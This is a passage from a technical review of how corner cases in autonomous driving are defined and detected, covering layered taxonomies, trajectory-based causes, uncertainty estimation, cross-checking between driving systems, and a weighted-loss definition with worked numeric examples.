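| **No added danger** | Ordinary driving | Novel scenario: an open railway crossing, or joining a motorway |

Breitenstein and colleagues have no name for the bottom-left cell, because familiar and harmless events are not corner cases.

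One of their risky scenarios is overtaking a slow vehicle by using the oncoming lane. Suppose a developer trains a second car only on recordings from roads where overtaking is forbidden. For that car, the same manoeuvre with the same gap to the oncoming traffic is an anomalous scenario. If the developer then adds 5,000 clips of overtaking, it becomes a risky scenario, but no number of clips would make it ordinary driving, because the oncoming lane stays dangerous. Joining a motorway, by contrast, is a novel scenario in Breitenstein and colleagues' example because the training data contained lane changes and turns but no motorway access. Adding suitable clips would make it ordinary driving.

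The grid's rows and columns are less independent than they appear. Joining a motorway is fairly safe for a driver who knows to speed up on the slip road, but a system that has never seen a slip road might stop at the end of it. An open railway crossing is harmless unless the car stops on the tracks. These scenarios add danger unless the car behaves sensibly, and developers can't assume it will when the event is new to it.

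Published labels also conflict. Breitenstein and colleagues classify a sudden lane change that forces the car to brake hard as anomalous, while Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner call a close cut-in risky. Each label could be right for a different training set, but the simulated cut-in came without a training set.

Bogdoll (2025) changes the scheme in his doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*. He defines an external anomaly as something in the car's surroundings that is improbable given the training data. If a risky scenario had to be known, it would not qualify, because the training data would already contain it, so he drops that requirement. Risky and anomalous scenarios then differ only in how likely a collision is. An overtaking manoeuvre stops being an external anomaly once the training data covers it. If the car still handles it badly, he would call the failure an internal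 anomaly.

### Detecting a sudden stop

A single image may show that the car ahead has its brake lights on, but not how hard it is braking. Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection for Anomalous Scenarios in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a detector could pick out sudden braking from video. They trained it on 38 simulated drives, with more than 30,000 images from four cities, in which no car braked that hard. In the 13 test drives, the car ahead occasionally braked suddenly to a stop. The researchers describe such braking as common in real traffic, so it is anomalous here only because the training drives lacked it.

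One network reconstructs the optical flow, which describes how each part of the image moves from one frame to the next. A second network predicts the next image. Both have learned only from normal driving. The detector looks only at the areas around vehicles and combines the two networks' errors into a score:

S = w_r · (S_r − μ_r) / σ_r + w_p · (S_p − μ_p) / σ_p

S_r is the flow error and S_p the prediction error. The detector subtracts each error's average μ on the training data and divides by its standard deviation σ. The weights w_r and w_p set how much each error counts. The researchers tried several weights and measured AUROC, for which 50% is chance:

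| Weight of flow error | Weight of prediction error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 79.1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 79.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 76.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 69.2% |

Next-image prediction, which Breitenstein and colleagues recommend for the scenario level, added nothing to the flow error, but the researchers still kept a small weight for it.

These figures come from tests that gave the detector the exact position of every vehicle. When an ordinary object detector located the vehicles instead, AUROC fell to 67%, meaning that an image with sudden braking scored higher than an ordinary one only about two times in three. Results ranged from 57% on sunny highways to 77% on rainy ones, with no clear trend. That is too unreliable for a warning in a moving car, even though the test used only one kind of event.

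### When an unusual path matters

Sudden braking is unusual and dangerous for the car behind, but many unusual movements are not dangerous. Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues based their taxonomy in *Space, Time, and Interaction* on this difference. They define a corner case in a trajectory dataset as "a highly relevant but mostly very rare and anomalous trajectory". Relevance depends on interaction with other road users, the surroundings, the traffic rules and, above all, the task.

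Their example is a pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes while a car is still far away. This is a corner case for training a model to predict pedestrian behavior, because the model should learn that people sometimes do this. It is irrelevant to safe driving, since she will be gone before the car arrives. If the car is close, it is a corner case for both prediction and driving.

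One common measure of danger is the time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed. For a car 200 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 50 km/h, it is about 14 seconds. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) criticises such fixed rules because they fail to anticipate kinds of unsafe behaviour that nobody has seen yet. It instead measures how far road users depart from a model of normal driving. Time to collision roughly corresponds to the rows of the grid and departure from normal driving to its columns, so an engineer needs both to place a scenario.

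Whether a movement is unusual also depends on the context. Rösch and colleagues describe a trajectory as a series of states x₁, x₂, … x_N, such as positions and orientations, and model the next state as

p(x_{t+1} | x_t, …, x_1, u_t, C)

Here u_t stands for control inputs such as braking, and C for context such as traffic rules, the weather or the driver's intentions. A car that runs a red light follows the same path as one that crosses on green, so its movement is improbable only when C includes the traffic light. Suppose 1,000 cars cross a stop line at 50 km/h, 998 of them on green and two on red. Judged by their paths alone, the two that ran the light are normal. But if 400 cars met a red light that day and 398 of them stopped, those two are only 0.5% of the cars that met a red light.

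Breaking a rule can also be the right choice. Rösch and colleagues describe an automated car stuck behind a parked ambulance on a road with a solid centre line. A human would readily cross the line, but a car that strictly follows the rules would wait, even though the unusual trajectory is the right one here.

### Ten causes and four kinds of evidence

The taxonomy sorts trajectory corner cases by what caused them and by the data needed to recognise them. The causes come from a processing chain that Rösch and colleagues designed for both humans and automated cars, drawing on a standard psychological model of how people process information:

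1. Perception recognises the surroundings and forecasts what others will do.
2. Decision making turns this into an intention, such as overtaking or giving way.
3. Goals and risk tolerance influence the decision.
4. Execution turns the intention into steering, braking and accelerating.
5. The body, meaning the vehicle or the person, carries out the movement.

Computing power (or attention, in people) and knowledge affect every step in the chain, and the environment affects it from outside. The chain does not quite match the division into perception, prediction and planning, because it includes forecasting in perception and detailed path planning in execution. Two more causes are errors in a dataset rather than on the road.

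| Cause | Example | Data needed besides the road user's own path |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Driving the wrong way down a one-way street after overlooking the sign | Surroundings |
| Decision making | Near collision while merging under time pressure | Other road users |
| Goals and risk tolerance | Tailgating | Other road users |
| Execution | Braking too little and rolling into a junction while giving way | Both |
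| Body | Burst tyre | None |
| Computing power or attention | Any of the above | Depends on the case |
| Knowledge | Taking a pedestrian who looks away at a crossing to be giving way | Other road users |
| Environment | Crash into a fallen tree | None |
| Trajectory recording | Tracking software loses a car | Not subdivided |
| Map and rule data | Priority sign missing from the dataset | Not subdivided |

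Seven of the causes have one category for each of four kinds of evidence: the road user's path alone, or the path combined with other road users, the surroundings, or both. The other three causes have one category each, for a total of 7 · 4 + 3 = 31 categories.

Rösch and colleagues list the "kick-down start", in which a driver floors the accelerator, among the corner cases that the road user's own path reveals. If the car accelerates at 4 metres per second squared instead of 1.5, it is about 11 metres further along after three seconds, at a legal 43 km/h. An acceleration sensor can detect that. But the start matters only if somebody was about to turn across the car's path, which the sensor can't detect. The definition requires a corner case to be relevant, but data on the car's own path can only show that a trajectory is unusual.

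### A cut bend and a slow approach

Rösch and colleagues illustrate the taxonomy with a crash from the simulator experiments of Kowol and colleagues. An oncoming driver takes a bend too fast, crosses into the other lane and hits a car that is obeying the rules. In the taxonomy, the cause falls under goals and risk tolerance, and the data needed are the driver's own path and the surroundings.

Detecting that a driver has cut a bend requires information about the surroundings, because cutting the bend makes the car's path gentler. A car's sideways acceleration is v²/r, where v is its speed and r the radius of its path. A driver who stays in lane at 40 km/h through a bend with a radius of 40 metres experiences 3.1 metres per second squared. A driver who takes the same bend at 50 km/h, but uses the oncoming lane to widen the radius of the path to 60 metres, experiences 3.2. The two accelerations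 are almost the same, but a map of the lanes shows that the second driver left the lane.

The cause is harder to establish. The taxonomy also lists driving too fast in a sharp corner as an example of bad decision making, and doing so in a *surprisingly* sharp corner as an example of missing knowledge. A driver who likes risk, one who judged badly and one who didn't know the road could all follow the same path. An oncoming car has to forecast that path and brake whatever the cause.

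Rösch and colleagues admit that a single category often isn't enough. If low winter sun blinds a driver who then fails to yield, the cause could be the environment, perception or risk tolerance, so they suggest assigning several categories. They also warn that annotators often can't identify missing knowledge from trajectories alone, and should then choose the step where the error becomes visible. Yet they label a real U-turn as a knowledge error. The U-turn comes from 13 hours of video of a junction in Braunschweig where drivers keep turning despite a sign forbidding it, and nothing in the trajectory shows whether the driver missed the sign or ignored it.

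Surprising behaviour can also be legal. Suppose a driver with right of way approaches a junction at 25 km/h, perhaps looking for a house number, while another driver waits in a side road. At 20 metres from the junction, the approaching car could still stop by braking gently at 1.2 metres per second squared, or it could continue and reach the junction in 2.9 seconds. Its path so far is consistent with both, and the waiting driver assumes the car is giving way and pulls out.

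Rösch and colleagues classify this misunderstanding under knowledge, and recognising it requires knowing both paths and the priority rules. They use "ego" for the road user who causes the corner case, here the driver who pulled out. If a self-driving car makes this mistake, its own trajectory is the corner case, even though the other driver's behaviour was the surprising part. In the example of the cut bend, the ego is the oncoming driver and the self-driving car is the victim.

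### The child behind the van

Sudden braking clearly belongs in the temporal layer. It is less clear that a child who runs out from behind a parked van does.

Before the child appears, the images show a street and a van. A video of the scene contains no more information about the child than one image does. Once she has stepped out, a single image shows a child, which every perception system learns to recognise. Looking at a sequence of images helps a detector only if the sequence contains something that a single image lacks:

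| Event | Where the information is | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes suddenly | In the change between images | Measuring motion |
| A turning car briefly hides a pedestrian | In earlier images | Remembering the pedestrian |
| A child has been behind the van all along | In none of the images | Driving more slowly, or moving to get a better view |

Two of the three anomalous scenarios that Breitenstein and colleagues describe resemble the last row. In one, the construction trailer hides the person completely. In the other, houses hide a driver who ignores a stop sign.

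A short calculation shows how little better recognition can do. Suppose the child becomes visible 10 metres ahead, directly in the car's path, and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared:

| Speed | Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.5 seconds | Hits the child at 45 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 0.25 seconds | Hits the child at 39 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 0.5 seconds | Stops just in time |

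Halving the delay still results in a severe crash, while slowing down beforehand avoids it. Breitenstein and colleagues propose training networks to prioritize pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at the edge of the visible area, so that the networks can detect a person from the first few pixels. That would usefully reduce the delay, but the car would still need to choose a suitable speed before there was anyone to detect.

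A real crash followed this pattern on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child who had run from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to the notice opening an investigation by the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026), other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*).

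By that account, recognition worked. If the car had braked equally hard over the same distance, it would have stopped from any initial speed up to about 16 mph, because √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9. These approximate figures suggest that the car would have stopped in time if it had been going slightly slower. The National Transportation Safety Board is examining how automated systems anticipate sudden pedestrian movements, especially in school zones, according to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*.

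Schmidt and colleagues would not call this a perception problem either. They describe pedestrians who jump out from behind cars as "risky but known", whereas Breitenstein and colleagues would list the child as anomalous. "Known" is probably the right label for a company with Waymo's mileage, since its cars must have recorded many people stepping out from behind parked vehicles.

A street with a parked van is also a very ordinary input, so it doesn't meet their definition. They put such events in a separate group, observability corner cases, where the current sample lacks the necessary context. A system has to infer what is missing from earlier images or from prior knowledge, for instance that children can appear near parked cars. They leave the treatment of time to future work. This limits their claim that their two types, semantic and co-variate, can describe all the earlier categories.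 In their own comparison, the risky scenario fits neither type, and the anomalous one fits only with reservations.

Their group also combines two problems with different solutions. Memory helps with the pedestrian behind the turning car but doesn't help with a child the car has never seen. In his thesis, Bogdoll treats missing visibility as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot remove. Training data can teach a model that perhaps one van in 10,000 hides a child who will run out, but not whether a particular van does. The car therefore has to decide how much risk to accept, and Rösch and colleagues take a similar view. In one of their simulated crashes, a bus hides a cyclist from a car approaching a roundabout. They attribute the crash to decision making instead of perception, because nobody could have perceived the cyclist and the driver should have allowed for one.

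### Without a separate predictor

If the car fails to brake for the driver who cut the bend, an engineer can check the forecast from UniAD's prediction stage, but a pure end-to-end network provides no forecast to check. Rösch and colleagues' list of causes therefore loses much of its detail for such a network. They already warn that errors in knowledge and computing power can appear at any step, which makes those two categories useless for a black-box system. A pure end-to-end network also merges perception, decision making and much of execution into one calculation. An engineer can still identify external causes such as a burst tyre, an icy road or a recording fault. The classification by data still works because it concerns the recorded paths and surroundings, as does the grid of seen and dangerous events, because an engineer can fill it in without looking inside the network.

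The 2019 definition is harder to apply because it requires something that the system failed to predict. An engineer could run a separate predictor alongside the network, but that would show what the predictor can't forecast, and the network may fail on other events. A more direct test is to remove the oncoming car in a simulator and check whether the planned path changes. If the path stays the same, the car had no influence on the plan, but the test doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the car or treated it as staying in its lane.

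For the hidden child, the lack of a predictor may even be an advantage. An end-to-end model can learn to slow down beside parked vans by imitating drivers who do so, without explicitly predicting that a child might appear. But if the recorded drivers passed the vans at full speed without incident, the model will learn to do that instead.

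## The method layer: corner cases caused by the model

In 2021, Heidecker and colleagues added the method layer for corner cases caused by the machine-learning model. A recording of such a case may show an ordinary street, whereas the cause of a sensor, content or temporal layer case, such as glare, a bear or a sudden stop, is usually visible. They discussed two causes in particular, epistemic uncertainty (gaps in what the model has learned) and adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model fail).

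The method layer had no levels until 2024, when Florian Heidecker and others divided it into input, model and deployment levels, based on the stages of building a model. Bogdoll uses the same three levels in his thesis.

### Input, model and deployment levels

| Level | Source of the problem | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Wrong labels, too few examples of a class, noise | Annotators labelled mobility scooters as motorcycles, and the model repeats the mistake |
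| Model | The network's design, or gaps in what it has learned | A detector that draws one straight box around every vehicle can't fit a bendy bus turning a corner |
| Deployment | A mismatch between the model's specification and its use | A model built for German traffic signs drives in Sweden, where speed limit signs are yellow |

Label errors belong to the input level. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019), which lists seven causes of uncertainty in perception, explains that annotators may disagree because a concept is unclear or the sensor data are poor, and that they may also make mistakes. Suppose they overlook one in ten pedestrians who are half hidden by parked cars. Training then penalises the network whenever it detects a pedestrian they missed. If the test labels have the same gaps, a network that found all 100 half-hidden pedestrians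 in a test set would appear to have raised ten false alarms.

Adversarial examples also belong to the input level in the 2024 division. The effect of a tiny change to an image can be illustrated with a very simple classifier that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "speed limit 30" and a negative one "no overtaking". The image has 200,000 pixels, the weights have an average size of 0.0001, and the total for a certain sign is +5. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by one grey level, always in the direction that lowers the total. The total then falls by 200,000 × 0.0001 = 20, and the classification changes to "no overtaking". Random noise of the same strength would shift the total by only about 0.04, because most of the changes cancel out. The same effect occurs in real networks, although they are more complicated.

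An adversarial attack works because of the weights the network has learned, so it could equally be classified at the model level. The input level also mixes wrong labels in the training data, which developers can correct before anyone drives the car, with adversarial signs, which the car encounters on the road.

The model level includes inductive bias, the assumptions built into a design before the network has seen any data. For example, a single straight box around the bendy bus either covers free road or leaves part of the bus outside. More recordings of bendy buses would not help, so developers would have to change the output format. Epistemic uncertainty is also on the model level, but more recordings often reduce it.

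Besides foreign road signs, the deployment level covers cars that don't deliver all the sensor signals a model needs, and confidence scores that no longer match the model's accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. A model calibrated on dry summer roads might still report 80% in winter but be right only 60% of the time, and a planner that relies on that score could brake too late.

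Heidecker and his co-authors acknowledge that the deployment level overlaps with the domain level of the content layer, since the effect is identical and only the origin may differ. Domain-level corner cases come from a change in the real world, while deployment-level ones arise because the training covered only part of a world that may not have changed. If a car fails on a snowy street because its model was trained only on summer images, the snow is a change in the world, but it is also a foreseeable condition that the training left out. An engineer can't tell from the image which level applies and would have to look up what conditions the developers had specified. The level matters for deciding who made the mistake, but the remedy in both cases is to record data in snow.

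### The person on the banner

One of the 2024 examples is a network that should detect vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, but mistakes a person pictured on a car's advertising banner for a real one. Heidecker and his co-authors concede that the network technically did nothing wrong, since the banner does show a person.

The example could go into at least four categories, depending on the explanation:

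| Explanation | Category | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar figure appears in an unusual place | Scene level (content layer) | Check whether the location makes sense |
| Annotators labelled pictures of people as people | Input level | Change the labels |
| The network uses one camera image and can't measure that the figure is flat | Model level | Add LiDAR or a sequence of images |
| Developers asked for "people" when the planner needed people who could step into the road | Deployment level | Change the specification |

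*One Ontology to Rule Them All* assigns people on a billboard to the scene level. The other three explanations can also be true of the same billboard, and each suggests a different fix. If the last one is true, the network did what its developers asked it to do.

The banner's speed affects how much harm the mistake can do. If the car carrying it is travelling at 50 km/h, the software can reject the human figure because nobody walks that fast. If the car is parked at the kerb, the figure is where a real pedestrian might wait, and a self-driving car that brakes would be reacting sensibly to a wrong list of detected objects.

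### A layer or a second axis

An event can belong to both the method layer and the content layer, as the banner does, although the word "layer" suggests it belongs to only one. In their 2021 paper, Bogdoll and colleagues separate descriptions of a corner case by experts, which use the sensor, content and temporal layers, from descriptions based on the limits of a method, which use the method layer. The method layer is therefore a second axis that describes why a model fails, while the other layers describe what is unusual on the road or in the sensor.

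Bogdoll's thesis makes the two axes more explicit by contrasting external anomalies with internal ones, which originate within the system and lead to wrong outputs. He calls the two "not mutually exclusive." In his examples, an anomaly is only internal if a model that can recognize pedestrians can't determine whether one is moving, but both internal and external if the model misses a pedestrian in a costume absent from its training data.

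Adding the other possible combination, the plastic giraffe on the lawn, shows that either axis can be empty:

| Event | Unusual on the road? | Failure in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary pedestrian, whom the model takes to be standing still | No | Yes |
| A pedestrian in a costume, whom the model misses | Yes | Yes |
| A plastic giraffe on a lawn, which the car passes correctly | Yes | No |

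The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) supports the separation. It distinguishes external uncertainty, which comes from the environment, from internal uncertainty, which comes from the prediction system and exists even with ideal inputs. So a model can mispredict a pedestrian's path even if the perception system has measured her position, speed and surroundings without error.

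However, the two axes are not fully independent. If a learned system misreads a bear, the cause lies in its data, design or specification. Almost every content-layer failure is therefore also a method-layer failure. The exceptions are cases where the sensor data don't contain the necessary information, such as the pedestrian 150 metres away in dense fog, whom no model could have detected.

The second axis is more useful than a separate method layer, because it lets an engineer record the bear and the missing training data together. The method layer could stay separate if it were reserved for failures with no visible cause, such as when a slightly darker image made a network steer into the guardrail. But an engineer would then have to rule out every other layer first, and would have to reclassify a failure as soon as somebody noticed something odd in the recording.

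### Whether the system makes the corner case

Pfeil, Wieland and colleagues (2022) emphasize the second axis in the title of their paper, *On Why the System Makes the Corner Case*. According to Bogdoll, they sort corner cases by three causes: anomalies in the external environment, internal functional constraints and conditions inside the system. A fallen tree would be an example of the first. The other two can occur even on an empty road. A lane-keeping function that can't steer through a tight bend has a functional constraint, and an overheated computer that processes images too slowly is a condition inside the system.

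The title's claim fits the bendy bus well, because the bus is a problem only for a detector that can only draw one straight box around it. The claim is less helpful before a system exists. Developers planning test drives need a list of things such as bears, tunnels and fallen trees, but they can't yet know which of them will be corner cases for their system.

Zhou and Beyerer (2023), in *Corner Cases in Data-Driven Automated Driving*, also start from the neural network. They relate its performance and robustness to the data available during development and validation, and demonstrate their taxonomy on real camera images and LiDAR point clouds. Bogdoll summarises the internal causes they identify as problems of interpretation by neural networks, and the external causes as influences such as sensor failures or unexpected behaviour.

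Data can be missing from validation as well as from training. According to Bogdoll, developers usually reserve 70 to 85% of a labelled driving dataset for training. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 images contains five images of people pushing wheelchairs, and developers set aside a random 20% for validation and testing. The probability that all five end up in training is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the developers then couldn't test how the model handles wheelchairs. If all five went into validation and testing, which is very unlikely, the tests could reveal a failure, but the model would have had no wheelchair images to learn from.

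These schemes define the boundary of the system differently. Zhou and Beyerer count a sensor failure as an external influence because it comes from outside the network. Bogdoll counts a dead pixel as internal because the camera is part of the car. Heidecker and colleagues put such faults in a sensor layer, separate from the content and method layers. The repair is the same in all three schemes, so the difference matters mainly for statistics. A company reporting what share of its corner cases were "internal" would get different figures from the same failures, depending on the scheme.

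### What uncertainty can reveal

If the model causes a corner case, a detector can look for signs of trouble in the model, usually uncertainty, without a list of strange objects. According to *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020), epistemic uncertainty should be high for an object that was missing from the training data. Aleatoric uncertainty, which more data can't reduce, should be high for a distant object with few LiDAR reflections or for a camera at night.

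Developers can separate the two by comparing the repeated runs of Monte Carlo dropout or the networks of a deep ensemble. Entropy then measures how undecided the answers are. For the class probabilities p, it is

H(p) = −Σ p · log₂ p

An even choice between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. The entropy of the averaged answer is the total uncertainty. The average of the entropies of the single runs is the aleatoric part. The difference between the two is the epistemic part, and it is large when the runs contradict each other:

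| Object | Answers from the runs | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant figure a few pixels high | All say 50% person, 50% post | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Person in an animal costume | Half say 95% person, half say 95% animal | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Person on a banner | All say 95% person, 5% poster | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Epistemic uncertainty should reveal cases like the costume. It does not reveal the banner, because all the runs make the same mistake with high confidence. Bogdoll notes that models tend to give high probabilities to wrong answers, and that the two types of uncertainty remain difficult to separate in practice.

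Heidecker has worked on this approach for instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, so that two overlapping pedestrians get two outlines. His University of Kassel publication list includes a 2023 paper on estimating uncertainty in an instance segmentation network by sampling and a 2024 paper on criteria for detecting corner cases from that uncertainty. Instance segmentation needs more than one criterion because a network can be certain about an object's class but uncertain about its outline. For instance, every run may classify an object as a pedestrian, while half of them place her foot on the kerb and half place it in the lane. Checking only the class probabilities would miss this difference in the outlines.

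*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2018) tested Monte Carlo dropout on a network that detects vehicles in LiDAR data and found that epistemic uncertainty was associated with detection accuracy. But because the method runs the network several times on each input, it processed only 0.3 frames per second on the graphics processor used, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 46 metres between results. Computers are much faster now, but several runs still take more computation than one. The paper recommended using epistemic uncertainty offline to choose recordings worth adding to the training data.

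### A second system that disagrees

A second, differently built system can reveal some errors that the first makes with high confidence. *Integrating End-to-End and Modular Driving Approaches for Online Corner Case Detection* (Kaljavesi, Su and Diermeyer, 2024) tests this approach on a research car at the Technical University of Munich. A modular system with separate perception, prediction and planning drove the car, while an end-to-end network ran alongside it using the same camera and LiDAR. A large difference between their outputs counted as a possible corner case.

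The network assigned each moment one of four classes, not an exact speed: 3 for no immediate danger, 2 for a warning, 1 for a pedestrian close by and 0 for "brake immediately". The detector raised an alarm if the class dropped while the modular system did not lower its target speed. It could therefore raise an alarm even when the car had already stopped for a pedestrian, since the target speed can't fall below zero.

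In the case that Kaljavesi and colleagues describe in detail, a partly hidden pedestrian entered the road. The modular system failed to react correctly and the safety driver braked. The network had recognised the danger, so the disagreement between the two systems would have given a useful warning. Although the modular chain could be inspected, the researchers could not trace the fault to a single module and suspected that several had contributed.

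Comparing the two steering paths worked less well. At each moment, the detector summed the largest and average sideways distances between the paths. When the modular system correctly moved out to pass a parked vehicle, the network's path stayed in the middle of the lane, because the driver it had learned to imitate in simulation could not steer around obstacles. The distance between the paths grew and would have caused a false alarm. The steering comparison found no genuine corner cases.

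The results therefore demonstrate that the idea can work. Kaljavesi and colleagues mention missed cases and false alarms for speed as well, but don't give error rates. Other road users also deliberately provoked some of the test situations on a private track.

If both systems make the same wrong decision, they agree, so the detector does not flag the error. Training on real recordings increased this risk because one of the end-to-end network's side tasks was to reproduce the boxes around objects that the modular system's perception had detected. The network may therefore have learned some of that system's blind spots.

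### Failures in seemingly normal situations

Bogdoll compared two models that had learned in different ways. Both had to decide which points in a LiDAR point cloud belong to moving objects and which to stationary ones. The model under test had learned from human labels in KITTI-360, a driving dataset. Its checker was self-supervised, meaning that it had learned from raw recordings without human labels. The checker works in four steps:

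1. It removes the ground and predicts where every remaining point will be in the next point cloud.
2. It estimates the car's own movement and subtracts it, so that a parked car should stay where it is.
3. It groups neighbouring points and keeps a group as possibly moving if the normalised standard deviation of its speeds is below 0.12.
4. It regroups the remaining points by their motion and labels a group as moving if its median speed is above 1.1 metres per second, a typical walking pace.

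The third step relies on the parts of a moving object moving together. Suppose five points on a cyclist have speeds of 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 metres per second. Their standard deviation is 0.14, or 3.5% of the average speed, so the group counts as moving. Five points on a wall may have speeds of 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second because of measurement noise. Their standard deviation is also 0.14, but that is 47% of the average speed, so the wall counts as stationary.

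Where the two models disagree, a person inspects the group of points and decides which model is wrong. The checking model also makes mistakes. It labels a pedestrian crossing the road at 0.8 metres per second as stationary, so it would disagree with the other model if that model were correct. It covers only points in view of the front camera and less than 25 metres away, which is about the distance a car needs to stop from 50 km/h.

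Bogdoll examined more than 20,000 frames from the related KITTI dataset by hand. In one scene, the checker exposed the supervised model's mistake of labelling a moving pedestrian as stationary. He reports that the method revealed systematic failures of the supervised model, "most often in seemingly normal situations". He also tested whether disagreement points to strange objects, using recordings whose anomalies are marked in CODA, the dataset of unusual road objects. In these recordings, the method was particularly sensitive to atypical objects that were hard for the supervised model to classify.

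The two findings are compatible, because most driving is ordinary. Suppose a model processes 100,000 frames:

| | Frames | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something strange in view | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Ordinary traffic | 99,000 | 1% | 990 |

In this example, 83% of the failures happen in ordinary traffic, although a strange frame is 20 times as likely to cause a failure as an ordinary one. Bogdoll's finding about where failures happen most often therefore doesn't show that strange situations are safe, or that the model handles them as well as ordinary ones. Comparing the risks requires the failure rate for each kind of situation.

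The finding is still a problem for taxonomies based on strange situations. A team that collected test clips using only the domain, object, scene and scenario levels would look for the 200 failures and could miss the other 990. The 2019 definition avoids this gap because it does not require the scene to look odd. Under that definition, an ordinary pedestrian about to enter the lane is a corner case if the system can't predict her movement.

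The 990 failures fit in the method layer, but they are hard to sort within it. Bogdoll did not assign the failures he found to the input, model or deployment level, because of the levels' complexity. For the pedestrian labelled as stationary, an engineer could correct the labels and retrain the model to test for an input-level cause, change the network's design to test for a model-level cause, or add recordings from the place of use to test for a deployment-level cause. Each test requires a new training run, and more than one might fix the failure.

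## Two mathematical definitions: high weighted loss and low training density

Bogdoll found that many failures happen in ordinary traffic, so a definition of corner cases can focus either on inputs where the model is likely to do badly or on inputs unlike those it learned from. Researchers have turned both ideas into formulas. Florian Heidecker and his co-authors published the loss definition in 2024, together with the input, model and deployment levels. It covers relevant inputs for which even the best available answer has a high expected error. The density definition, from Schmidt and colleagues, covers inputs that have almost no probability under the training data.

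### Building the loss formula

A loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. In the simplest version, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1. For a new image x, nobody knows the right answer yet, but one can average over the possibilities. If p(y|x) is the probability that the truth is y, the expected loss of the answer ŷ is a sum over all possible truths:

Σ l(y, ŷ) · p(y|x)

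Suppose a dark figure ahead has an 80% chance of being a person and a 20% chance of being a post. The expected loss is 0.2 for the answer "person" and 0.8 for the answer "post", so the lowest achievable expected loss is 0.2.

That number is the same whether the figure is 15 or 150 metres away. Heidecker and his co-authors therefore multiply each loss by a relevance weight w(x, y, c), where c stands for the context of the task, such as the distance to the object or the weather. An input is a corner case if the lowest weighted expected loss exceeds a threshold τ:

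min Σ w(x, y, c) · l(y, ŷ) · p(y|x) > τ

The minimum is over all possible answers ŷ. (The published formula has "arg min", which would give the best answer itself instead of its loss, but the accompanying text compares the loss with the threshold.)

Let the weight be 10 for a figure 15 metres away and 1 for a figure 150 metres away, and let τ be 1:

| | Near figure | Far figure |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted expected loss of answering "person" | 10 · 0.2 = 2 | 1 · 0.2 = 0.2 |
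| Weighted expected loss of answering "post" | 10 · 0.8 = 8 | 1 · 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Lowest value | 2 | 0.2 |
| Corner case? | Yes | No |

Here the weight depends only on distance. It can also depend on what the object is, and it seems natural to give overlooking a person a higher weight than braking for a post. If, for the near figure, overlooking a person has a weight of 10 and mistaking a post for a person has a weight of 1, the answer "person" has a weighted loss of only 0.2, and the near figure is no longer a corner case. Raising the weight for an overlooked person to 1,000 doesn't change this, because "person" is still the best answer.

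This is reasonable if the car acts on the best answer, but many networks choose the most likely class. If the near figure has only a 30% probability of being a person, such a network answers "post", with a weighted expected loss of 10 · 0.3 = 3. The best answer is still "person", with a loss of 0.7. The formula uses this lower loss, so the input stays below the threshold even though the network's answer carries a serious risk.

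### Whose probabilities?

The result also depends on whether p(y|x) is the true probability or the model's estimate. For example, the true probability that a clearly visible sofa on a motorway is an obstacle is about 100%, so the lowest expected loss is about 0 and the sofa is not a corner case. Under the true probabilities, only inputs that even a perfect model would be uncertain about could be corner cases. More data can't remove that uncertainty, yet Heidecker and his co-authors describe corner cases as inputs where more training examples should improve the model.

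The definition matches that description only if the probabilities come from the model, because the model's uncertainty includes gaps in its knowledge. The paper does use the model's probabilities. Its worked example takes them from a trained classifier, and it proposes computing the score in a moving car, where the right answer isn't available.

The model's probabilities then have to be calibrated. If the network assigns a 95% probability of "person" to figures that are people only 80% of the time, the near figure with a weight of 10 scores 10 · 0.05 = 0.5 instead of 10 · 0.2 = 2 and no longer counts as a corner case.

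A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. With two classes, 95% corresponds to a gap of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 between the raw scores, and 80% corresponds to a gap of 1.39. Dividing by T = 2.1 therefore corrects the confidence from 95% to 80% without changing which class ranks first. Developers choose T using validation data, and Heidecker et al. warn that the correction is useless if the data on the road differ from the validation data. Corner cases often differ in this way, so the score is least reliable for some of the inputs developers use it to find.

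### Who sets the weight and the threshold?

Developers have to choose the weights and the threshold, since the definition comes with no standard values. Only the ratio of the weights to the threshold matters, because multiplying all weights by ten has the same effect as dividing the threshold by ten. In the table, a threshold of 0.1 would make both figures corner cases and a threshold of 3 would make neither.

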